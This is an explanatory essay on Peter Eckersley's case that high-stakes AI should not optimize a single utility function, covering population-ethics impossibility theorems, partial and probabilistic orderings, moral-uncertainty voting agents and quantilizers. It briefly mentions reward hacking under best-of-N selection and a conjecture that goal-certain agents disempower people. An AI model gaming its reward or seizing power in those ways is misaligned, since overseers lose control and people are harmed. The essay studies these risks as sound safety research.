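# Peter Eckersley's case against giving AGI a utility function, and his proposed alternatives

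## Why did Eckersley think a powerful AI should not have a utility function?

Peter Eckersley, an Australian computer scientist who died in 2022, argued in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) that AI systems with power over people's lives should not optimize a single number. Engineers usually define a machine-learning system's goal as a number to maximize or minimize, such as a reward, a loss or an expected benefit. Eckersley held that no such number can represent what is good for a population, because no consistent ranking of outcomes can satisfy several widely shared ethical principles at once. He took the proofs from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, and applied them to AI design.

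Eckersley spent most of his career on other subjects. He joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, in 2006 and became its chief computer scientist. In its obituary, EFF credited him above all with encrypting the web, through projects such as Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites. In September 2018 the Partnership on AI, which works on good practice for AI, announced him as its first director of research and mentioned his earlier attempts to turn ethical and safety concerns into mathematical constraints. He later co-founded the AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit.

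Eckersley thanked the late activist and programmer Aaron Swartz for inspiring the paper and making the first attempt at the question, and the philosopher Toby Ord for a detailed framing of it. Amanda Askell, who helped with the research, presented an early version as a poster at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2017. Eckersley posted the full paper on 31 December 2018 and took it to the SafeAI workshop in 2019. Its subtitle is "or why your AGI should not have a utility function". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of what people can.

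### What he was objecting to

A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a single number, so that comparing the numbers ranks any two outcomes. The ranking that results is a total order: a consistent ranking in which, of any two outcomes, one is better or they are equal. Write a ≤ b for "b is at least as good as a". A total order then has three properties:

- Totality: for any a and b, either a ≤ b or b ≤ a.
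- Transitivity: if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c.
- Antisymmetry: if a ≤ b and b ≤ a, then a and b are equal.

The argument uses only the ranking, not the size of the numbers, so replacing a score with an ordered list would not affect it. Eckersley groups value functions, reward functions, loss functions and preference orderings together.

Eckersley's argument is about the objective that designers build or train into a system and that the system then uses to choose between options. A system has no utility function, in his sense, if its built-in standard leaves some comparisons between options open. In a trivial sense, every system has a utility function, since even a falling stone maximizes a function that assigns 1 to whatever it actually does and 0 to whatever it might have done instead. Eckersley's argument does not apply to functions of this kind, which an observer can write down only after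 watching the behaviour.

### Four conditions that run in a circle

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no rule can meet every item on a list of reasonable demands. The most famous is Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem about voting. Eckersley set it aside because some of its assumptions may not hold for an AI system, including the assumption that one person's preferences can't be compared with another's. But Arrhenius (1999) observed in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* that comparing welfare between people, the standard remedy for Arrow's result, leads to a new impossibility result, this one about populations.

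The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of such results, and Eckersley used two. One shows that any total order of populations must entail at least one of six unwelcome conclusions. The other requires only four conditions. In *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, Thomas reduced its proof to three steps, which are easy to follow with numbers. Let 0 be the welfare of a life neither good nor bad for the person living it, 1 to 3 the welfare of lives barely worth living, and 100 the welfare of an excellent life.

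| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 | 100 | Quality: at least as good as D |
| B | 1,000 at 101 and 1,000,000 at 1 | 1,101,000 | about 1.1 | Dominance Addition: not worse than A |
| C | 1,001,000 at 2 | 2,002,000 | 2 | Inequality Aversion: at least as good as B |
| D | 1,001,000 at 3 | 3,003,000 | 3 | Egalitarian Dominance: better than C |

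Dominance Addition is the principle that making everyone in a population better off and adding further lives worth living does not make things worse. It covers the move from A to B. Under Inequality Aversion, if the badly off are numerous enough, a population in which everyone has the same middling welfare is at least as good as one split between a few at the top and many at the bottom. This covers the move from B to C, in which the thousand lose 99 each and the million gain 1 each. Egalitarian Dominance, which is close to a truism, is the principle that a population in which everyone is equally well off is better than another of the same size if all its members are better off than anyone in the other.

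In a total order, "not worse" means "at least as good", so D is better than A. The Quality Condition forbids this. It requires that at least one population of excellent lives be at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living, whatever its size, and A is supposed to be such a population. The argument doesn't depend on the particular figures. The condition that justifies the levelling guarantees only that some number is enough, so a reader who finds a million too few can substitute a billion. A reader who finds A unimpressive can make it larger and happier.

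Familiar rules each avoid the circle by rejecting one of its comparisons. Adding up welfare ranks D highest, which violates Quality. Averaging welfare makes B much worse than A. A rule based only on the best-off person's welfare, which Arrhenius calls Maximax, ranks A above D but rejects the move from B to C, which levels welfare. One can even rank all populations as equally good, which violates only Egalitarian Dominance.

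The contradiction does not depend on totality. Because A is at least as good as D, D is better than C, and C is at least as good as B, A is better than B, which violates Dominance Addition. No step assumes that every pair has a ranking. Arrhenius designed his 1999 theorem, which uses related conditions, for rankings that may leave some populations incomparable (neither one better, and the two not equally good). Giving up the total order therefore does not make it possible to satisfy all four conditions in full. Eckersley saw partial orders, which leave some pairs unranked, as a milder way of falling short of the conditions.

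### The replies he rejected

Eckersley granted that the stakes are lower for present systems, which change the world only a little, but he thought that the same tensions already affect decisions by bureaucracies and decision-support tools. He thought that asking people for feedback helps, though people often miss important principles and can make chains of decisions with bad consequences. The route from A to D is one such chain, and a reviewer who saw one step at a time would have little reason to object to any step. Eckersley worried most about tools that users are not inclined to question.

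A second reply is that the theorems may threaten only objectives that somebody writes down, and that a machine could instead learn its values from people piecemeal. Eckersley's example is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine treats human behaviour as evidence about a goal it does not know. He called learning from human feedback promising but denied that it solves this problem. If training produces a utility function, the theorems apply to it at every stage. The training data may also contain the conflict. Human raters comparing population A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A may well prefer the first in each pair, which makes their preferences circular. A network that gives each population one score cannot reproduce all four answers, so it will override one of them, possibly without anyone having decided which. Eckersley also raised the philosophical worry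 that pooling the preferences of people who exist now may already favour them over people who do not exist yet.

A designer might try to fix an exchange rate between the competing goals, for example by scoring a population as its total welfare plus 30,000 times its average. A then scores 3,100,000 and D 3,093,000, so the Quality Condition seems to hold. But if D were ten times as large, still at welfare 3, it would score 30,120,000 and rank above A. Eckersley argued, without these figures, that a weighting that looks sensible for the present population could stop giving the average any real influence once technology allowed a much larger one. He thought more elaborate mixtures were no better, whether a "parliament" in which ethical theories vote or a function that favours whichever goal is doing worst. Any weighting of total welfare that rises without limit eventually ranks some version of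 D above A. A weighting that levels off can avoid this, but it still yields a total order and so must violate one of the other conditions.

Learning and exchange rates both lead, then, to the simplest reply, which is to accept one of the unwelcome results. The usual candidate is that a large enough D is better than A, which Derek Parfit put at the centre of population ethics in 1984 and named the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley answered that it would at present be irresponsible to build any of these choices into a system, because there is so much uncertainty and no political consensus about which principle to give up.

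Some philosophers think the choice is clear. In *In Defence of Repugnance*, Huemer (2008) used almost the same numbers and presented the result as a proof of the Repugnant Conclusion. He started with a million people at welfare level 100, moved to the same million at 101 with 99 million more at 1, and ended with all 100 million at 3. He defended the first step on the grounds that everyone who would exist in either world has a selfish reason to prefer the second. He attributed the contrary intuition to bias. In his view, people imagine living in each world and ask which they would enjoy more, which ignores how many people each world contains, and they struggle to imagine the difference between very large numbers anyway. Eckersley cited this defence and did not try to refute it.

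*What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, a 2021 statement by Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues in the journal *Utilitas*, partly supports Huemer's position. Its 29 signatories agreed that a theory of population ethics need not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion to be minimally adequate. Toby Ord signed, and so did John Broome, whose own theory Eckersley had cited as an example of the uncertainty he wanted. If the signatories are right, an acceptable theory need not satisfy Quality, and the other three conditions are consistent because adding up welfare satisfies them all.

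This weakens the impossibility result more than it weakens Eckersley's reply. The signatories neither endorsed nor opposed the Repugnant Conclusion, disagreed about their reasons, and hoped only that experts might someday agree on an approach. Huemer conceded that most philosophers still reject the Repugnant Conclusion. Some commenters on *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary* (Spears 2021), a forum post by one of the signatories, complained that the statement reported opinion and offered little new argument. But those opinions are the relevant evidence for Eckersley's claim that no consensus exists, and he seems to have been right about that.

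But a lack of consensus is weaker support than Eckersley needed, because it only gives a reason to doubt which ranking is correct. Someone can have that doubt and still believe that a correct and complete ranking exists. Eckersley moved between this point and a stronger claim, that people are sometimes "torn" between goals that cannot be traded against each other at all. Only the stronger claim implies that a complete ranking would misdescribe ethics. The weaker one is a reason for caution about installing any single ranking, and even a convinced follower of Huemer could share that caution when the system belongs to an army or a public hospital.

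### An ethical "type error"

Eckersley concluded that machine-learning researchers should avoid totally ordered objectives in high-stakes applications, because systems with such objectives appear to suffer from an ethical "type error". Programmers use the term for code that supplies the wrong kind of thing, such as a word where the program needs a number. He did not simply ask for better objectives because adjusting the weights in a utility function cannot fix this error if there is no complete ethical ranking, or if nobody can yet identify one. He put it more casually in MIT Technology Review's *Giving algorithms a sense of uncertainty could make them more ethical* in January 2019: "We as humans want multiple incompatible things."

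The paper's title refers to AGI, but most of Eckersley's examples are narrower systems. He discussed weapons that weigh soldiers' lives against civilians', risk scores that balance public safety against the harm of imprisonment, and medical systems that allocate doctors' time and laboratory tests. Only the last item on his list, open-ended AI that takes important actions without its designers' input, resembles AGI. He dismissed the popular example of a self-driving car that must choose whom to hit as too rare to deserve the attention.

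The population theorem applies to some of these examples better than others. Quality and Dominance Addition compare populations of different sizes, whereas a court's risk score normally concerns defendants and a public who exist whatever the judge decides. For such cases Eckersley relied on a looser claim, that similar conflicts are likely among almost any competing goods, such as freedom, knowledge and fairness. He cited recent impossibility results showing that a risk score cannot in general meet several standards of fairness at once. This is a difficulty for courts, but the results do not produce a circular ranking of outcomes, and a legislature could respond by choosing one standard. Zuber and colleagues raised a related doubt about whether such problems matter in practice. Because real populations have limits, theories that imply the Repugnant Conclusion and theories that avoid it may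 agree on every decision anyone can actually face.

A medical system whose choices affect fertility is closer to the situation the theorem covers, and a system that shapes policy over generations is closer still, since it would be choosing how many people ever live. The formal argument therefore applies better to AGI, which the paper's title mentions, than to the courts and weapons discussed in its text. Eckersley's other concern about AGI was that an agent certain of its goal will tend to disempower everyone else. This was a conjecture and does not follow from the theorem.

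## What did he propose instead, and what did he prove about it?

Eckersley proposed building uncertainty into the objective in one of two ways. Designers can leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, or they can have the system assign a probability to each comparison, such as a 70% chance that one outcome is better than the other. For both designs, he proved a lower bound on how much uncertainty the objective must contain when ethical conditions together produce a circular ranking of outcomes.

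### Leaving some pairs unranked

A partial order is transitive and antisymmetric but need not be total, so a comparison can have four results: better, worse, equal or incomparable. If a is incomparable with b, then b is incomparable with a.

Eckersley wanted the fourth result because he thought existing systems misread people's answers. Some systems let a person comparing two actions answer "I don't know" or "I don't mind". They treat "I don't know" as no information and "I don't mind" as a sign that the actions are about equally good, and they still build a total order. He thought that people who give these answers are sometimes torn between goals.

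If you are indifferent between two options, a small improvement to either one settles the choice, but if you are torn, it may not. Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, quotes an example from Derek Parfit. Life as a writer might be no better for you than life as a doctor, which might be no better than life as a slightly less successful writer. Yet the more successful writing career is clearly better than the less successful one. If you were indifferent between medicine and the less successful writing career, the more successful one would have to be better than medicine too. Being torn also differs from being uninformed, and Parfit thought that this kind of imprecision would remain even for someone who knew all the facts.

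Eckersley did not fully distinguish between options whose ranking is unknown and options that have no ranking. He described a partially ordered objective as one on which some comparisons "cannot be known with certainty", which fits an unknown ranking better. His proof works on either reading, but the difference matters in practice because a system that doesn't know the ranking has a reason to try to learn it.

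### Why one gap is never enough

Suppose a condition requires a ≤ b. A partial order can meet this requirement, violate it by ranking a above b, or leave the two incomparable. Eckersley called the last case "uncertain satisfaction" and regarded it as a weak kind of failure. He proved that avoiding a cycle requires at least two conditions to be uncertainly satisfied, though he had hoped one would be enough.

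Take n outcomes and n conditions that together require

w₁ ≤ w₂ ≤ … ≤ wₙ and wₙ ≤ w₁.

Suppose that only the last condition is uncertainly satisfied, so that wₙ and w₁ are incomparable, and that all the others hold in full. By transitivity, the others imply w₁ ≤ wₙ, which contradicts the assumption that the two are incomparable. The conditions form a circle, so the same argument applies whichever one is the exception. Eckersley credited the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah with suggesting the proof strategy.

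He added in a footnote that only two gaps are needed. Cutting a circle in two places leaves two separate chains, with no ranking between members of different chains. This concedes much less than a view Arrhenius had considered in 2004, on which moral theory gives no guidance on cases that involve a cycle.

The formal statement mistakenly uses "at least as good as" for every step. A circle of such steps is not contradictory, because all the outcomes could be equally good, so at least one step must be "better than". In the example of the four populations, that step is Egalitarian Dominance, which requires D to be better than C. The proof still works with this correction. If Egalitarian Dominance is the only condition left uncertain, the other three give D ≤ A ≤ B ≤ C. They therefore still rank the two, making C at least as good as D, which contradicts Egalitarian Dominance.

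### What the gaps buy

One way to resolve the population example is to keep D better than C and C better than B, but leave A incomparable with all three. The large population of lives barely worth living is then not better than the thousand excellent lives, and B is not worse than A.

The partial order still fails the Quality Condition as written, which requires A to be at least as good as D. It supports only the weaker claim that A is not worse than D. Dominance Addition, in its ordinary wording, requires only that the change from A to B not make things worse, and incomparability satisfies that. The concession on Quality is substantial, because most people who dislike the Repugnant Conclusion believe that A is better than D, and this partial order does not support that belief.

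Some impossibility theorems do depend on totality. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, Arrhenius (2000) proved the six-condition result that Eckersley cited, but he conceded that the proof fails if some populations are incomparable. In that case, showing that one population is not better than another doesn't show that the second is at least as good as the first. He doubted that this was a good way to avoid the result, because anyone who judges populations by welfare alone, and accepts that different people's welfare can be compared, would have to explain why a very happy population cannot be compared with a barely happy one.

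Other theorems, including the 1999 result mentioned earlier, allow for incomparability from the start. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proved a stronger one using conditions he considered harder to deny. In both theorems, four of the five conditions require an "at least as good as" ranking, so a partial order that leaves one of the required comparisons open violates that condition.

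Where the gaps go also matters. Parfit, who proposed a similar escape in 2016, put one at a step that levels welfare. In his example the best lives fall from 101 to 99, and he suggested that this loss of quality makes the two populations only imprecisely comparable. Arrhenius replied that the worse-off people in the example rise from 95 to 99, so it is hard to see any conflict of values. He also showed that a large levelling can be broken into steps in which one person loses slightly and many others each gain at least as much. Few people would feel torn about such a step. A gap could still go between populations of different sizes, though Arrhenius thought a difference in size alone was less likely to cause imprecision than a clash of values.

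### Broome's vague neutral level

The theory that Eckersley cited as apparently meeting his bounds puts the gaps in exactly those comparisons. It comes from John Broome's 2004 book *Weighing Lives*, and Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, gives the formula. Each life contributes its welfare minus a fixed amount ν, and the value of a population is the sum of these contributions:

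value = Σ (wᵢ − ν)

The neutral level, ν, is the welfare at which adding a person leaves the world equally good. Broome held that this level is vague. Rabinowicz uses an account of vagueness on which a comparison is definitely true only if it is true for every acceptable value of ν. Suppose the acceptable values run from 1 to 4.

| Population | Value if ν = 1 | Value if ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A: 1,000 people at 100 | 99,000 | 96,000 |
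| B: 1,000 at 101 and 1,000,000 at 1 | 100,000 | −2,903,000 |
| C: 1,001,000 at 2 | 1,001,000 | −2,002,000 |
| D: 1,001,000 at 3 | 2,002,000 | −1,001,000 |

B, C and D are the same size, so changing ν never alters their order. A comes last if ν is 1 and first if ν is 4. So exactly two of the four comparisons in the circle are unsettled, A with B and D with A, which is the minimum Eckersley's theorem allows.

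Broome thought of this as vagueness, not incomparability. Each acceptable ν gives a complete ranking, but it is indeterminate which ranking applies. The comparisons on which all these rankings agree still form a partial order, so the theory suits Eckersley's purpose. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, also identified vagueness about value as a promising way to escape such theorems, or at least soften them.

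*The Good, the Bad, and the Ethically Neutral* (Bykvist 2007) sets out a dilemma for Broome's theory. If ν is low, the theory leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. If ν is high, miserable lives can be better than a larger number of lives worth living. With ν at 4, for example, 10,000 people at −50 have a value of −540,000, which is better than D. Vagueness helps Broome because neither conclusion is definitely true if ν has a wide range of acceptable values, but he acknowledged that a wide range has "incredible" implications of its own.

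One of Rabinowicz's examples shows the problem. Adam and Eve have welfare levels of 30 and 40. A change reduces both to 3 and adds 100 people at the same level. If ν is 1, the total value rises from 68 to 204, and if ν is 3, it falls from 64 to 0. So if both values of ν are acceptable, it is indeterminate whether the change is for the worse, even though it leaves Adam and Eve far worse off.

Incomparability has the same effect. In *Should We Value Population?*, Broome (2005) called it "greedy", because adding people in a way that is supposedly neutral can cancel out real harms and benefits. He applied the point to global warming, which he expected to kill tens of millions of people and change how many are born. If worlds with different populations are often incomparable, the change in population will probably cancel out the badness of the deaths, and global warming will count as neutral.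 Broome found this absurd. He expected taxes and social security to raise the same problem, because they affect who is born. In the later *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, he cited an estimate of about 7 million deaths a year by 2100 if the world does little to slow warming.

Rabinowicz defended incomparability by arguing that calling an addition neutral only denies that it makes the world better or worse by itself. He said this never implied that one could ignore the addition when other things change too. His argument may save the philosophical idea, but it does not help a system that has to compare policies. Eckersley's theorem gives the minimum number of comparisons a theory must leave open in a cycle, but does not limit how many it leaves open elsewhere. A theory that leaves only two open in the textbook example may fail to rank the options in most large decisions.

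### Probabilities over complete rankings

Eckersley's other design always gives some answer. An uncertain ordering is a function Z that takes two outcomes and returns the probability, on the available evidence, that one is better than the other:

Z(a, b) = P(a is better than b), and Z(b, a) = 1 − Z(a, b).

For simplicity, he gave outcomes that appear equally good a probability of 0.5, so that value could mean a tie or complete ignorance. One justification for this design is that a correct total order exists but nobody knows which it is. He thought the design also suited the view that nobody can ever know. Either way, the doubt is about which total order is right, so the design fits his point about the lack of consensus better than his claim that people are torn.

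The matching theorem is that if no total order can satisfy all n conditions in a cycle, at least one of them has a probability of 1/n or more of being broken. Every ranking that the system considers possible breaks at least one condition, so the expected number of broken conditions is at least 1. That expected number equals p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ, where pᵢ is the probability that condition i is broken. If every pᵢ were below 1/n, the sum would be below 1, which is a contradiction.

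Eckersley's proof of the same bound is longer. He started from the inequality Z(x₁, x₃) ≤ Z(x₁, x₂) + Z(x₂, x₃), which holds because any ranking with x₁ above x₃ must put x₁ above x₂ or x₂ above x₃. He extended it around the cycle and found that the largest risk is smallest when all the risks are equal. In the workshop version, he numbered the outcomes from zero, so the bound appears as 1/(n + 1) for a cycle of n + 1 steps.

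A three-step cycle shows that the bound can be reached. Suppose the conditions require outcome A to be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A (these are not the populations above). Suppose also that three rankings each have a probability of one third.

| Ranking, best first | A better than B | B better than C | C better than A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | yes | yes | no |
| BCA | no | yes | yes |
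| CAB | yes | no | yes |
| Probability that the condition holds | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Each ranking is consistent and breaks one condition, so each condition has a one-third probability of being broken. No other set of probabilities can bring all three risks below a third. If a network judged each pair separately and reported 90% for each condition, no set of probabilities over rankings could match its outputs. Eckersley noted that an agent relying on such outputs would have self-contradictory preferences.

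For the four-step population cycle, the bound is 25%. Reaching it would be odd, because the system would have to give a quarter of its probability to rankings that violate Egalitarian Dominance, the one condition of the four that is nearly a truism. If the system treats Egalitarian Dominance as certain, at least one of the other three conditions must have a violation probability of a third or more.

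The bound gets weaker as cycles get longer. In a cycle of 100 steps, every condition could have a 99% probability of holding, although they cannot all hold. The theorem also allows certainty. A system that simply added up welfare would satisfy the bound by breaking Quality with probability 1 and the other three conditions with probability 0. The theorem shows that no system can be confident in all the conditions at once, but the case for spreading the risk among them rests on Eckersley's earlier argument that it would be irresponsible to pick one to sacrifice.

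### How this differs from a learned reward model

Eckersley thought that uncertain orderings would be convenient when a machine-learning model does the comparing, ideally after training on the judgments of many people about many situations. Reward models, which developers use to train chatbots, look much like this. People compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices. A common formula turns two scores into a probability:

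P(people prefer a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. These numbers resemble the values of Z, but they are more limited because they come from a single score. The differences in score around a cycle add up to zero, so at least one of them is zero or negative, and the matching condition has a probability of 50% or less, however long the cycle is. By contrast, the three rankings in the table give every condition a probability of 67%.

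If a third of the raters hold each of those rankings, every condition wins by two votes to one, and the scores that best fit the votes are all equal. The model then predicts 50% for every pair, so this disagreement produces the same predictions as indifference among all the raters.

The next stage of training discards even the probabilities. Developers usually train the chatbot to earn a high score, often with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. An answer that scores slightly higher than another then ranks above it just as definitely as one that scores much higher. The score is a utility function in Eckersley's sense, regardless of any uncertainty in how it was learned.

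A designer can preserve more of the disagreement by training separate reward models on different groups of raters, or by training one model to predict a range of scores for each answer. But if the designer then averages the scores to choose an answer, each answer again gets a single number, which restores the total order. To keep comparisons open, the designer also needs a decision rule that uses the disagreement.

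## How would an AI choose when its objectives do not settle the matter?

Eckersley considered how to choose in such cases the largest difficulty with partially ordered objectives. A partial order lets an agent discard any option that is worse than another available one. If several options remain, the agent needs a decision rule, a procedure for turning its objective into a choice. Eckersley suggested six: do nothing, ask a human supervisor, choose at random, search harder for a clearly better action, treat the remaining options as equally good or, if the agent is very capable, do research to break the tie. He thought none of these was ideal but expected some to work, depending on the application.

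Treating unranked options as equal is the least attractive response, because it destroys rankings the agent was sure of. In Parfit's example of the writer and the doctor, if the more and the less successful writing careers both counted as equal to the medical career, they would also have to be equal to each other. Doing nothing can be worse than choosing either option, as when a hospital system cannot rank two patients and so gives neither of them the free bed. Searching for another option helps only if a better one exists, and research helps only if there is a ranking to discover.

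Eckersley gave MIT Technology Review a medical example of how a system might ask people to choose. It would offer doctors three treatments, one that maximizes the patient's life span, one that minimizes suffering and one that minimizes cost, and let them decide. Carla Gomes, a computer scientist at Cornell, had tried similar techniques in a system that evaluates proposed dams in the Amazon basin, which would supply clean energy but disrupt rivers and wildlife. Offering options suits decisions like these, where somebody has the time and authority to choose, much better than it suits a weapon with seconds to act. The designer also still decides which options to offer, and a system that offers only the best treatment for each separate goal could omit one that does fairly well on all three.

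Choosing is harder still when the agent does not know what its actions will lead to. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, complained that orthodox decision theory gives no advice here, because it treats anyone with incomplete preferences (preferences that leave some pairs of options incomparable) as irrational. A puzzle from the philosopher Caspar Hare shows why advice is needed. Suppose you cannot rank two prizes. A coin toss decides which goes in the left box and which in the right, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. However the coin fell, you still cannot rank the contents of the two boxes, because a dollar doesn't settle the comparison. Yet the left box offers the same chances of the same prizes, plus a dollar. Comparing the results case by case therefore leaves the choice open, while comparing the overall chances favours the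 left box. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, added a new puzzle about such choices and developed a theory to deal with it, so the rules for partial orders are still being worked out.

### Which option is likeliest to be best?

Eckersley thought uncertain orderings were more flexible because the agent can use the probabilities. He offered two rules. Under the first, the agent chooses at random among the actions that are sufficiently likely to be best, giving more weight to the likelier ones. Under the second, it takes the action most likely to be best if that action leads the runner-up by some margin δ, and otherwise asks for supervision. With a margin of 20 percentage points, it would act if the top two actions had 60% and 30% chances of being best, but ask if the chances were 45% and 40%. He accepted that any such rule will sometimes break an ethical condition, if only through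 inaction. Choosing at random would at least avoid sacrificing the same objectives every time, which he thought was closer to how wise and cautious people handle dilemmas.

Under both rules the agent considers all the options together, which matters in the earlier example of three equally probable rankings, ABC, BCA and CAB. An agent that accepted any swap with a two-thirds chance of being an improvement would trade A for C, C for B and B for A, ending up where it started. Each option has a one-third chance of being best, so under the margin rule the agent asks, and under the sampling rule it picks one of the three at random with equal probability.

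However, Eckersley's function Z, which compares two outcomes at a time, doesn't contain enough information to apply either rule. Suppose the agent gives the rankings ABC and CBA a probability of one half each. Every pairwise comparison is then 50%, as it would be if the agent considered all six possible rankings equally likely. But B has no chance of being best in the first case and a one-third chance in the second. The designer therefore needs a model of whole rankings, which Eckersley admitted might be computationally inconvenient.

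Both rules can also miss a good compromise. In the first case, B comes second in both rankings, but neither rule would ever select it. Rankings also don't show how much better or worse one option is than another. A treatment with a 60% chance of being slightly better than the alternative and a 40% chance of being disastrously worse is still more likely to be the better of the two.

### Weighing ethical theories against one another

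Philosophers who work on moral uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which ethical theory is correct, have a standard way to take the stakes into account. The agent gives each theory i a credence Cᵢ, its probability of being right, and multiplies this by the score Wᵢ that the theory gives an action. It then chooses the action with the highest total:

expected choiceworthiness = Σ Cᵢ Wᵢ

The sum makes sense only if the theories share a scale. As Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) note in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, a theory scored in millionths of a unit will swamp one scored in whole units, and nobody knows how to convert a utilitarian's scores into those of someone who thinks lying is wrong in itself. Even with a common scale, the method gives every action one number, so it is still a utility function and the impossibility theorems apply to it.

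In population ethics, the method also tends to let one theory determine the choice. In a 2017 paper that Eckersley cited, Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord showed that as populations grow, maximizing expected value increasingly favours the options ranked highest by the total view and closely related theories, even if the agent thinks those theories improbable. At the earlier exchange rate of 30,000 to one, an agent with 99% credence in average welfare and only 1% in total welfare will still prefer a population with lives at level 3 to a thousand excellent lives once that population reaches about 96 million.

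A moral parliament replaces the sum with delegates who bargain or vote, and each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to the credence it is given. Eckersley rejected this along with other ways of setting exchange rates between objectives, and he was right about any parliament whose decisions form a complete ranking. But a parliament need not produce one. If three delegates rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

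In a paper first posted in 2020, Ecoffet and Lehman built agents that vote in this way. They used small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards somebody else. A simple utilitarian theory counted every harm, while a simple deontological theory counted only harms that the agent caused. They aimed to give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, whatever the size of its scores.

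In their first method, Nash voting, a separate subagent represents each theory and spends a limited budget of votes for or against actions. Reinforcement learning taught the subagents to vote tactically. In a single trolley problem each spent everything, so the theory with the higher credence won however many people were on the track. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row, the subagents had a reason to save votes, and the numbers began to matter. A harder version added a third option:

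| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man onto the track | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley into two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing and let it hit X people | −X | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is the obvious compromise if X is large and the credences are close, but Nash voting never chose it, apart from minor artifacts.

The second method, variance voting, prevents tactical voting by calculating the votes from each theory's scores. It rescales the scores so that every theory has the same average spread across the situations the agent meets, then adds them up, weighted by credence. These agents did choose the compromise, but adding an option that neither theory favored could change their decisions. When Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action, scored −300 by the utilitarian theory and −10 by the deontological one, the agents often switched from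 diverting the trolley to doing nothing. Doomsday widened the spread of the utilitarian scores more, so rescaling shrank the difference between one death and several. For a single decision with ten people on the track and one on the siding, the formula makes the agent divert the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. With doomsday available, the threshold is about 77%.

Variance voting also brings back the single objective that Eckersley wanted to avoid. Ecoffet and Lehman observed that once the spreads settle, training the agent is equivalent to training it on one reward, a weighted sum of the theories' scores. Nash voting does not reduce to such a sum, but its training was often unstable, and they suspected that it could select an action that is worse than another by every theory's scores.

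Later work has changed the way theories combine. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) ranks them by priority, so that a planner deciding whether to steal insulin satisfies the higher-ranked theory first. This needs no exchange rate between theories, but a higher-ranked theory prevails even when little is at stake by its standards, and theories of equal rank need another mechanism. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proposes letting context shape the credences, which Ecoffet and Lehman had kept fixed.

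### Choosing without maximizing

Mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal without pushing for the highest attainable score, addresses a different worry, that the designer may have left something important out of the objective. *New paper* (2015), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) post announcing Jessica Taylor's work on the subject, gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market whose objective does not account for whether it causes a crash.

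Taylor's solution was the quantilizer. The designer supplies a trusted distribution over actions, for instance the actions a competent human trader might take, with their usual frequencies. The quantilizer orders these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q and draws one at random, in proportion to the trusted frequencies. If γ(a) is the trusted probability of action a, the quantilizer's probability of choosing it is at most γ(a)/q. So for any cost c that is never negative,

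expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the trusted distribution.

If human traders cause a crash once in a million choices and q is 1%, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000 choices. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know how much harm a crash would do, or never thought of crashes at all. A maximizer has no such limit, and will cause a crash whenever that is the most profitable action.

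Eckersley called his sampling rule "satisficing" or "quantilized" and cited Taylor, but the rule lacks the trusted distribution that Taylor's quantilizer samples from, so Taylor's bound does not apply to it. Suppose a human trader would take an action one time in a million, and the agent thinks that action is 60% likely to be best. Under Eckersley's rule, the agent takes it with a probability of at least 60%, which is 600,000 times the human rate. A quantilizer with q at 1% could raise the human rate at most 100-fold. As the agent becomes more certain, Eckersley's rule approaches ordinary maximizing.

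A designer could combine the two ideas by drawing from the trusted distribution and keeping only actions that are likely enough to be best. If those actions make up a fraction s of the distribution, expected harm is at most 1/s times what it would be under the full distribution. This bound is reassuring if s is a tenth but nearly worthless if s is a millionth. Repetition weakens any such bound. An agent that quantilizes six successive steps separately, with q at 10%, could make a particular sequence of actions a million times likelier than under the trusted distribution.

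Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does not expect the benefits of quantilizers to justify their drawbacks, because they restrict an agent's planning everywhere, even where maximizing would be harmless. But a similar method, best-of-N sampling, is already used with language models. The language model writes N answers, and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. This makes no answer more than N times as likely as it was before selection, so N corresponds to 1/q. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies the threshold beyond which stronger selection raises the measured reward but lowers the true reward, and gives an algorithm for finding it. In a toy example, the algorithm stopped exactly at the threshold. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also uses best-of-N sampling, but subtracts a penalty from the score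 of any answer that is untypical of the language model, because reward models are least reliable on such answers.

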